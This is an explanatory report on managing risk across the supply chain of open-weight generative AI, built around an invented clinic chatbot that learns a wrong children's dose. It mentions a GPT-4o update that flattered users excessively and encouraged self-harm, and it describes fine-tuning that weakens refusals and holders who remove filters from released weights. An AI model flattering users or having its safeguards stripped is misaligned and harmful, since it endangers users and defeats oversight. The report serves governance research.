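# Risk management for open generative AI built by many parties

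## How an open model is assembled, and by whom

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts until the outputs resemble the examples in the training data. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, change it and share the changed copy. For example, volunteers may have collected the data behind a clinic's chatbot, a company trained the model, a stranger modified it at home, and a small firm built the product. Risk management means finding, judging and reducing the harm such a system could do, even though no single party made all of it or can see all of it.

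All the parties and components that go into the finished system make up its supply chain, which EU law calls the value chain. The model is only one component. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, gathered more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other institutions and found that many of them blurred the boundary between model and system. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the parameters fill. The system is the model plus everything around it, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Courts already have to make this distinction. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them, not with the developer of the underlying model, because components of the system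 had led the model to produce the material.

### What "open" covers

The word "open" can refer to the files a developer publishes or to the permissions that come with them, and people often confuse the two. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness from openness. Completeness is how much of what went into a model the developer releases. Openness is whether the licences let others use, study, change and redistribute the released material without restriction.

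In common usage, an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its training data and training code usually stay private.

An open-source model has to meet a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, finished version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer who calls only the weights open source must meet the same requirements.

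The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires information about the training data but makes an exception for the data itself. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the exception with medicine as a leading example, since the law often forbids sharing patient records. It adds that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a small niche of models trained only on open data. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not because they lacked required components or had incompatible terms. The definition has no safety requirements, and the Initiative treats responsible development as a separate issue.

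Some releases are open only in their licence. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes publishers who label a model Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but keep the training data or training code to themselves. OpenMDW 1.1, a licence for models that the Linux Foundation released in May 2026, by design covers only what the publisher chooses to share. A downloader can therefore learn from an open licence what she may do with the files, but not whether they include the one she wants to inspect.

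LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's AI arm, turns the distinction into a grading scheme with 17 components and three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a data card with summary statistics, and a model card, which describes how the model was made, its uses, its limits and its test results. Because Class III requires neither training data nor training code, a release can comply fully with the framework and still fail the Open Source AI Definition. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and only Class I includes the datasets.

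An outsider can test how an open-weight model behaves but cannot look up which training example made it behave that way. Data information would help them find out where a dataset came from, but somebody would have to open the data itself to find one wrong number in a table.

In May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers approved a non-binding typology with four tiers: Open Source AI with Open Data, Open Source AI, Open Weights AI, and Weights Available AI. The last tier covers weights whose licence restricts commercial use, geography or purpose. "Open Weights" is narrower here than in everyday usage because it requires an open-source licence. Few models qualify for the first two tiers. The analyst firm RedMonk sorted 40 models that were not closed and found half in Open Weights and half in Weights Available. Models in the same family can fall into different tiers. RedMonk's *How to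 Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under an Apache licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive one.

Organisations disagree about whether the "open source" label will hold for AI. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) states that the Open Source AI Definition "did not gain support" and that usage has moved to "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the G7 text, replies in effect that the ministers' criteria broadly follow its definition, with a tighter limit on withholding data. The disagreement matters less if publishers list which components they release and under what terms. The G7 asks for such a list as a minimum, and the next party in the chain needs it too.

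### How people change a model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data to suit a task or field. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that this can make the model safer or less safe, depending on the intent and skill of the person doing it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights in selected layers. The result is a small file that works only with the right base model. Engineers call this file an adapter, but policy writers use the same word for the party that changes a model.

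Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one, most simply by taking a weighted average of their weights. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes two popular refinements. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts where the models have moved the same weight in opposite directions. DARE drops part of the changes and rescales the rest. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) presents merging as attractive because public libraries already hold many fine-tunes, commonly as LoRA files, and merging lets anyone combine them.

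The components of an open model are not always compatible. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked three LoRA files for one version of a Mistral model and found that one declared a different version as its base. The researchers merged only the other two. On a set of school mathematics problems, one simple merging method stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unmerged baseline, a naive merge did measurably worse, and DARE did worst. The merging method therefore affects performance even when the components are sound, so a merged model needs its own tests.

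Compression makes a model smaller so that it fits on ordinary hardware. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with less precision and loses some accuracy. In distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers; Google made its open Gemma models from Gemini this way. The second model can inherit behaviour from the first without containing any of its weights. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. The application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question.

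### The parties

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, drew up its account of the chain after a 2024 workshop with GitHub. It divides risk measures among base developers, who train the original model; adapters, who change it; hosts, who store and distribute it; and application builders, who put it into a product. Dataset makers have no column of their own. The job of sourcing and filtering training data falls to the base developer, with the adapter in a secondary role. For a chain that begins with other people's data, that is a gap. With dataset makers and users added, the division looks roughly like this:

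| Party | What it changes | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | The examples from which a model learns | Its own records and sources; seldom who trains on them | Its own published copy and the terms of use |
| Base developer | The original weights and the first safeguards | Its training data, training runs and tests | What it releases and when; not the copies others have downloaded |
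| Adapter | The weights, by fine-tuning, merging or compressing | The files it downloaded and its own data; earlier data only if public | Its own release and the documents that go with it |
| Host | Usually nothing in the model | Files, model cards, download counts, complaints | Listing, access and removal on its own platform |
| Application builder | Instructions, filters, connected documents and tools, the interface | The product at work and, if it keeps logs, the conversations | Whether and how the model reaches users |
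| User | The questions | The answers and the situation they apply to | Whether to act on an answer |

The base developer knows the most about the model but loses control of it on release. White and colleagues say open models are distinctive partly because nobody can withdraw access to them or monitor their use. The application builder can switch off its own product within minutes, but it may know the model only from a file name and a model card.

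Partnership on AI stresses that the chain of parties behind an open model is not linear, since fine-tuning may happen several times or never, and one company may fill several roles. A host that also runs models for its visitors can monitor usage much as an application builder does.

### How large the ecosystem is

Hugging Face is the largest host. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 3,030,698 public models, 1,028,533 datasets and 1,461,709 Spaces (hosted applications and demonstrations) created there by 2 September 2026. For 2025, the platform reported just over 2 million models and 500,000 datasets.

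Most of these models have very few users. According to Hugging Face's spring report (2026), about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 drew 49.6% of all downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026) count about 1,500 mainline language models as the foundation of the ecosystem. Intermediaries also matter, because many users get their model from them. Independent developers raised their share of downloads from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and the individuals and small groups among them concentrated on compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's base models.

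Nobody has a firm count of derivatives, the models that people make by changing or combining earlier ones. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. That same month, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in which models count as derivatives, and uploaders themselves declare most of the information about which model each was made from.

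### The clinic's assistant

In an invented example, volunteers collect dialogues between doctors and patients and publish them as a dataset. One dialogue contains a table of children's doses, where a misplaced decimal point makes the dose of one drug ten times too high. Separately, a company trains a base model and publishes the weights and a model card, but not the training data or training code. The company has trained the model to refuse certain requests, including requests for help misusing medicines.

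A university group downloads both and fine-tunes the model on the dialogues. The new model discusses illness far better than the base model. It has also learned the wrong dose, and it refuses less often, which nobody at the university intended. The group publishes its weights, its code and a link to the dataset. Anyone can inspect what the university added, but the derivative is still only an open-weight model because the company's code and data information are missing.

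A hobbyist likes the university's model but finds it stiff. She merges it with another fine-tune of the same base model that is good at plain explanations, compresses the result to run on an office computer, and uploads it under a new name. The host stores, lists and distributes it. A small firm finds the model, connects it by retrieval to a clinic's leaflets and opening hours, adds instructions and a chat window, and sells the clinic an assistant for patients and reception staff. A parent then asks the assistant how much of the drug to give a child.

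Risk management has five stages. The first is to identify what could go wrong. For example, medical training data may contain false doses, and fine-tuning may weaken refusals. The second is to analyse how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, for instance by asking the medical assistant several hundred dosage questions and having a pharmacist mark the answers. The third is to evaluate whether that much risk is acceptable for this use. An error rate acceptable to a novelist researching a plot would be too high for a clinic. The fourth is to treat the risk, which could mean correcting the training data and retraining, blocking dosage questions, sending them to a nurse, or dropping the product. Some risk remains after treatment, called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide to accept it. The fifth is to monitor the assistant in use and return to the first stage when a problem appears.

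Partnership on AI sorts its 15 measures differently, into prevention, detection and response. Ten of them fall under prevention, which makes sense because nobody can recall released weights. Such frameworks tend to assume that one organisation can carry out every stage. In the clinic's chain, the firm could switch off the assistant and the volunteers could correct their table within a day, but the firm does not know about the table and the volunteers do not know about the clinic.

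## Why frameworks written for one developer do not fit

The firm that sells the clinic its assistant could follow a standard risk framework line by line and still not learn about the wrong dose. Such frameworks tend to rest on a single-actor assumption, the premise that one organisation knows, tests, controls and can correct the whole system. It bundles five narrower assumptions:

1. One party knows how the model came about.
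2. The model that someone tested is the model that people use.
3. The developer knows what people will use it for.
4. Someone can monitor the model, restrict it and withdraw it.
5. Someone has the authority to accept the risk that remains.

Frameworks written for one developer come in two kinds. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI. Its central text, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A revision is under way. In frontier safety frameworks, developers of the most capable models set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do about them.

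### Where the assumptions enter

NIST asks an organisation to document how it selected its data, to explain and validate its model, and to map the risks of every component, including third-party data and software. Most of this knowledge is spread across the parties in the clinic's chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why users may never hear of risks that others have created. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, usually for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. A risk may also appear only when components are combined.

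The clinic has all three kinds of problem: the company withholds its training data, the volunteers never noticed the decimal point error, and the refusals weakened only when the university combined a well-behaved model with ordinary-looking dialogues. System safety engineers would expect the third problem because they treat safety as a property of the whole system, as Paris and Rismani (2025) explain in *When Openness Fails*. Checking the company's model or the dialogues alone would not have revealed it.

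NIST also asks for evidence that the system an organisation is about to deploy is valid and reliable under conditions close to actual use. Frontier frameworks similarly use capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines as levels of performance that trigger particular protections. Both approaches work well when people use the same model that the developer tested. In the clinic's chain, the company tested only its base model, before three other parties changed it or built on it. The company's refusal scores may be accurate for the base model, but nobody at the clinic runs that model.

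The map function begins with a system's intended purposes, types of users and settings of use. Ziosi and colleagues report that this is hard even for a single frontier developer, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. With five parties, the separate statements of purpose also leave gaps. The company built a general model, the hobbyist wanted plain explanations, and the firm wrote down "leaflets and opening hours". Each statement is true, but none mentions dosing children. An organisation also has to decide where its responsibility stops, and Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list a system's dependencies or to say who is responsible for the points where components join.

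Open release undermines the assumption of control more than any other. NIST asks organisations to monitor systems in production. It also asks them to have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any that depart from their intended use, in a passage reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Frontier developers depend on control too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that those with closed models often combine safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of their use policies.

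Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The clinic's assistant would keep working even if the company deleted its own repository.

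The last issue is the authority to accept residual risk. NIST expects executive leadership to take responsibility for risk decisions, and the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance. Older safety industries express that tolerance as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Applying such limits requires someone who can estimate the risk of the whole aircraft or plant. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do and often leave out the circumstances that make harm more or less likely.

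The director of the clinic's supplier can sign a form accepting the residual risk, but she has never heard of its two main sources, the false dose and the weakened refusals. The parties before her accepted, at most, the risks of their own releases.

Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, conclude that NIST's framework focuses mainly on one entity using one system and mentions supply chains only in passing, within the govern function. This is a little harsh, because the map function also covers third-party components, and NIST concedes that those in charge of one part "often do not have full visibility or control over other parts". NIST also calls for contingency plans in case a third party's high-risk data or AI system fails, which would help the clinic, and the firm can write such a plan without anyone's cooperation. But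 most of the other provisions involve managing suppliers, which requires an organisation to be able to identify them, question them and get an answer, and the firm knows its supplier only by a username.

### The protocols that need a developer in control

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) checks an existing framework for this problem. It was published in November 2026 by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The paper reviews the six stages, from risk identification to governance, of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had issued in July. For each stage, it identifies the protocols that rely on developer control, shows where they fail under open release, and proposes a version that works without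 that control.

The July framework fit open models least well in mitigation. For models that are tolerable only with extra protection, it relied on checking customers' identities, restricting the inputs and outputs of the developer's interface, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. All of these measures require users to reach the model through the developer. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's interface, so the developer can't check who they are or filter their inputs and outputs.

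A developer can still publish a guard model, a second model that screens questions and answers, alongside the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues see some value in it because it helps prevent accidental misuse and gives application builders a starting point. This matters in the clinic case because the firm has no wish to remove a dosage filter and would probably have used one if the hobbyist had passed it on.

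Correction and monitoring are also harder with open models. The operator of a closed model can roll out a fix to everybody at once, while a fix to an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. To monitor an open model, the developer has to rely on indirect signals, such as abuse of its own hosted service or tests of derivatives that others have uploaded. The developer still needs its risk committee and review board, but their decisions do not bind those who fine-tune or redistribute the model. The estimate of residual risk is also less certain, because it depends on whether safety training will survive later changes. Tse and colleagues respond in part with more cautious thresholds for open releases.

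This analysis is a close reading of one document, and both organisations have a stake in it, since Concordia AI co-wrote the original and Z.AI publishes open weights. Still, the framework's dependence on control is easy to see once pointed out, and it matches what Casper and colleagues say about closed developers generally. The framework's scope is a greater limitation. It covers only models near the frontier and leaves out loss-of-control and systemic risks, for which Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that openness increases the danger. Its red lines concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would not cover an error like a misplaced decimal point. It says that adapters, hosts and application builders need their own governance, but covers this in much less detail than the developer's role. It also doesn't settle who is responsible when someone modifies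 a released model for harmful purposes.

### Many hands

Loss of control explains why the company cannot repair the clinic's assistant, but not why the university, the hobbyist and the firm never had the doses checked, though each could have.

Part of the explanation is the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as a barrier to accountability in computing, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning. On this account, a person deserves blame for a harm if she caused it through a faulty action. When many people contribute, it is harder to tell who caused the harm. The volunteers made the typing error, but an error in a table hurts nobody until someone relies on it. The university trained a model on the table but never offered the model to patients. The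 hobbyist never opened the dataset, and the firm wrote none of the medical content.

Cooper and colleagues combine this with the idea from political science that accountability needs an actor that has to explain itself and a forum that can question it and perhaps impose consequences. The parent can question the clinic, and the clinic can question the firm. The firm can message the hobbyist, but she can ignore it.

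For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged possible harms but almost always regarded addressing them as a job for someone elsewhere in the chain, which Widder and Nafus call dislocated accountability. One interviewee, whose work was far from any finished product, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who had built translation demos from open-source parts, declined full responsibility for the framework he had used, assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead who worked closer to the users was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers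 for him.

Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that others can use without looking inside. Modularity is a sensible way to organise a large project, but it also accustoms engineers to treating everything outside their own part as somebody else's business, which they can do in good faith. The engineer with the translation demos began his interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be of interest for ethics.

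Even willing developers would sometimes have lacked the knowledge to assess the risks. A student building cancer-detection software told the interviewers that he could not judge the limits of his dataset because he did not know how the X-ray machine worked. Similarly, the hobbyist could read every row of the dose table and miss the error, since it takes a pharmacist or a doctor to spot it.

The twenty-seven interviews predate today's open generative models, and they show how engineers reason but not how common the attitude is. Later work mostly builds on the finding without measuring it again. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates it as background, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records let each participant plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations separately from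 the dilution of responsibility inside one. This distinction is useful because a company where too many people share responsibility still has a chief executive who can assign it to one person, while the clinic's chain has nobody in that position.

Developers' distance from their users is partly a choice. One company in the interviews offered its software both as a free open-source download and as a download that required email registration. The employee preferred registration because it let the company know who its users were and write to them.

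### What relaxed checking costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this attitude can do. Suppose the university, the hobbyist and the firm each check the model before passing it on, and each check misses 40% of faults. If the checks are independent, a fault reaches the clinic only when all three miss it, which happens 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

| Arrangement | Calculation | Share of faults missed |
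|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each catching 60% | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 6.4% |
| One checker relaxes and catches 20% | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 12.8% |
| All three relax and catch 20% each | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51.2% |
| All three rely on the same test, which catches 60% | 0.4 | 40% |

To each checker, relaxing seems to do little harm. If the hobbyist trusts the other two to do their part, cutting her own effort raises the share of missed faults by only 6.4 percentage points. But the university and the firm can reason the same way, and if all three relax, eight times as many faults get through as when all three are careful. Together they then miss more faults than one careful checker, who would miss 40%. If each of the three catches less than about 26% of faults, the clinic would be better off with a single careful checker.

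The shared test is the more deceptive case because every party has done its checks. All three might run the same public set of medical exam questions, see a good score and record a pass. The clinic's file would then list three checks that amount to one. For any particular fault, the result is more extreme than the 40% average, because the test either includes a question about that drug at a child's dose or it does not. If it does not, all three runs will miss the fault.

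Real checks fall somewhere between independent and identical, and nobody has measured these rates for open models.

### Closed models have supply chains too

These problems predate open-weight models. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool for finding signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool's developer bought its voice recognition model from another company. Brown warns that small businesses selling such services may lack the power or access to deal with every risk, whether the components are open or not. A firm that rents a closed model usually knows no more about its training data than the clinic's supplier does, and it cannot examine the weights.

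Closed chains also have a weakness. According to legal scholarship reviewed on the site Jotwell, supply chains are consolidating around a few providers that may become too big to fail. Open weights probably ease that problem by giving customers alternatives.

A closed model also doesn't guarantee that people use the version someone tested. The GPT-4o episode began when the supplier updated the model, so a business that had tested its product the week before was now running a different version. A downloaded model, by contrast, stays the same until its holder changes it. Tse and colleagues add that customers can override a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning services, and that providers see little of what happens downstream.

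The gaps in knowledge, intended use and authority over residual risk are matters of degree. They tend to be wider in open chains because, as Casper and colleagues observe, open models more often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across national borders, while closed development is relatively centralised. A closed supplier also knows who its paying customers are.

A closed developer can filter, suspend or roll back its model, though it may be slow to do so. Once the weights are released, each party controls only its own copy or product, and nobody can make these changes to all the copies. Anyone who holds a copy can also remove the filters or retrain the model without telling anybody. This makes the testing problem worse than in a closed chain, because there is no limit to the number of untested versions.

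Some open models come from a single firm, which trains them, publishes the weights and runs its own product on them. The NIST framework fits that product about as well as it fits a closed model, since the firm knows the data, tests what it runs, reads the logs and can shut the product down. The firm has no such control over copies of the weights. OpenAI was the only developer named on the release of gpt-oss-120b, but it still can't recall the model. Whether a single-developer framework fits therefore depends more on the deployment than on the model. If the clinic had bought its assistant directly from the company that trained the base model, most of the five assumptions would hold for the clinic's deployment, but the hobbyist's merge would still be circulating under its new name.

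## Safety documentation: who writes it and what gets lost

The firm that sells the clinic its assistant cannot question the volunteers, the company or the university, so almost everything it learns about the model's past has to come from documents. Three kinds exist for this purpose. A dataset sheet describes the data, a model card describes the weights, and a system-level document describes the finished product.

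### What each document contains

According to White and colleagues, a dataset sheet, or data card, should cover why and how someone collected the data, what the records look like and what uses the collector intended. Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* provides a template with tick boxes for health data and children's data. It has separate questions about sensitive details that the makers collected on purpose and those that nobody meant to collect but a reader could infer. These questions protect the patients in the volunteers' dialogues, but a child who might get the wrong dose depends on the field for known limitations.

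*Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) matches each section of a dataset card to the kind of employee who would fill it in. A data manager describes the sources and annotators, a data architect explains the data fields, and a data analyst describes the limitations. The volunteers have no such staff and can document little beyond where the dialogues came from.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 while at Google. Hugging Face later adopted it as a text file with a header of structured fields (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). White and colleagues recommend that a card cover the model's intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations. If a card leaves out a test result, a later party with the weights can test the model again, but it can't use the weights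 to replace missing information about the model's history.

The system-level document, often called a system card, covers the model and the instructions, filters, documents and tools around it. Only the application builder can write it, but much of it depends on what earlier parties disclosed. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on questions for firms that build a hiring tool on somebody else's language model. They found that such a firm needs technical information from the model's developer, and that gaps in this information also make it harder for the tool's users to oversee the results. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, complain that many system cards are too general to act on.

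| Part of the documentation | Who can write it | What the next party needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and checking of the data | Dataset maker | Whether anyone qualified has checked the content |
| Original training and safeguards | Base developer | The exact version, and the test questions so that others can repeat the tests |
| Changes to the weights | The adapter who made them | The parent models, the added data and the method |
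| Test results | Anyone with the weights | Which version the tester used, and how |
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Each party, for its own release | The uses that nobody has tested |
| Filters, documents and tools around the model | Application builder | What happens when a question falls outside them |

### The clinic's documents, one handover at a time

The volunteers' sheet gives the number of dialogues, the licence and the method for removing patients' names. It includes the phrase "may contain errors" under limitations. The volunteers know that no pharmacist has read the dose table, but they don't mention it, and the university assumes the phrase is a formality.

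The university also gets the company's model card, which reports that the base model refused 98% of requests for help misusing medicines. The company hasn't shared the test questions, so the university can't repeat the test after fine-tuning to see whether the figure still holds.

Instead, it copies the 98% figure into its own card, along with the rest of the company's safety section. The card is better than most because it names the base model and links to the dialogues, but the hobbyist who reads it can't tell that the figure describes a different model.

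Her card lists the two models she merged, the merging method and the file size. For compressed models, *Learning From the Best* (2026) recommends stating the quantization method, the base model and how much quality the user should expect to lose. She gives the method and the parent models but has not measured the loss. She also leaves out the dialogues, because she never opened them. The firm could find them by following her link to the university's card and then the university's link to the dataset, but nothing on her page gives it a reason to look.

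The firm states in its product sheet that the assistant answers from the clinic's own leaflets. It doesn't mention that the model answers from its training when no leaflet matches a question, so the clinic's staff believe that every sentence about medicines comes from a text they approved.

The misplaced decimal point doesn't appear in any of these documents because nobody knew about it, but better documents could still have given somebody a reason to check the doses.

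### What the cards on Hugging Face contain

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 66.4% of public models and 71.1% of datasets on Hugging Face had a card by September 2026, counting any card regardless of its content. Among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% had a model card, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Whether such a policy is binding depends on the licence.

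The safety figure is a poor measure of quality because it is a count of keywords. Chae and colleagues based the keywords on NIST's catalogue of generative AI risks. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, they include any word that begins with "capabilit". For information security, they include "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" therefore counts towards both categories, which were the two most common, with 256 and 288 models. The count would miss a warning such as "nobody has checked these doses".

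Chae and colleagues also found that popularity did not predict how deep the documentation went. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance keywords (R² below 0.01). This result covers only the top 500 models, so it can't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. The developer mattered more than downloads. Meta's and Google's cards had many keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. For datasets, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise it, found documentation for 86% of the 100 most-downloaded but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

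Mamirov and colleagues came closer to measuring quality by rating each topic in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the architecture, the evaluation metrics and the computing power required. About 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% bias and fairness, and about 20% interpretability, or how well people can explain the model's outputs. Many of the safety sections were superficial. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, which makes it hard to compare models or search for a particular warning.

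The naming problem also affects automated audits. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used one extraction tool to turn the documentation of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable bills of materials. The tool found a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of the models, limitations for 16.74% and datasets for 39.35%, but no statements of intended use. Model cards use 97 different headings for usage, so that zero is probably due more to the tool than to the cards. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Even if the tool is partly responsible for that too, a check for whether the field exists would have passed almost all of the records.

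The share of cards that contain safety information is 75%, 65% or 10%, depending on the audit. The audits used different samples and different methods. One counted words, another rated sections and the third extracted fields.

Dataset cards look worse on the points that matter to the clinic. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, analysed 11,682 datasets that had a card and at least 500 downloads, using automated methods and a manual check of a sample. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report her finding that 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. The 2024 audit was much more favourable, with 14 of the 17 recommended subsections each filled in more than half the time. The studies probably differ in which cards they included and what they counted as an answer, as a decline over two years seems unlikely to explain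 the gap. Kapitsaki describes her work as preliminary.

Documentation also gets thinner as developers adapt one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared parent models with their derivatives and found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. Around 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording marked them as automatically generated. A shorter card is enough if it links to a good one for the right parent model, but that parent can be hard to identify. For *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, a study of compact and derived language models, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) had experts check 200 records of where such models came from. The experts could establish the parent model's family in 79% of cases, but the exact parent in only 28%. Lu, Qian and Jin chose the records to calibrate their method, so the percentages may not hold for all derivatives.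 Knowing the family would not help the hobbyist much, because two versions from the same family can refuse quite different requests.

### Why developers leave things out

In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who document generative models on Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub. Most fine-tuned other people's models, while a few distilled models or trained them from scratch. They worked in companies, in universities or on their own, and nine let the researchers study their model cards.

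Some developers were unsure what belonged in a model card. Open-source programmers are used to brief instructions and to asking each other questions in chat channels, and several doubted that long sections on ethics suited that culture. One developer had documented his model's biases at length and never received a comment about them. Another said that if he had to choose something to evaluate, he would take "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". Some also left out details of their training data because it contained copyrighted material, and one asked why anyone would want to advertise weaknesses.

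Developers were also unsure how to measure what they wanted to report. A developer of storytelling models found no suitable benchmark, so he left benchmark results out of his model card. An academic team knew that its model invented facts but had no systematic way to measure how often, so it could give only a general warning. Teams with specialist help did better. One such team reported tests for gender and racial bias in its card and warned that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked.

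Confusion over who should write the documentation is the problem closest to the clinic's case. One developer saw no need to report bias because the training dataset was public and other people might already be testing for it. Another told users to check the model again in their own application. A third worried that describing appropriate uses could make him liable for misuse, and a fourth pasted the same disclaimer into every card his team produced. The university could reason like the first developer, the company like the second and the hobbyist like the fourth. Each position would be defensible, but none of the three would have written anything about doses.

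Widder and Nafus had found the same attitude among AI engineers. Tang and colleagues add that their interviewees often could not see enough of the chain to fill the gaps, even when they wanted to. Tang and colleagues suggest giving each party a visible role. For example, a base developer would document the training data, a fine-tuner would report tests in its field, and whoever deploys the model would keep the list of suitable uses up to date. In the clinic's chain, the base developer cannot document the dialogues, because other people collected them and the university added them later.

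The researchers interviewed only people in the United States or the EU. The interviewees had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably cared more about it than most. The researchers did not interview readers. Several developers believed that nobody reads safety sections, but their evidence was mainly a lack of comments, and a firm can read a model's card and reject the model without commenting.

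### A safety card for the clinic's model

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. It has three main parts:

- **Heritage** covers the base model and its exact version, any merging or further training, and the influence of other models. Influence includes training on another model's answers, even if no weights passed between the two.
- **Alignment provenance** records how developers trained the model to behave as they wanted, for instance to refuse dangerous requests. For each stage of training, the writer states whether the feedback came from people or from another AI model.
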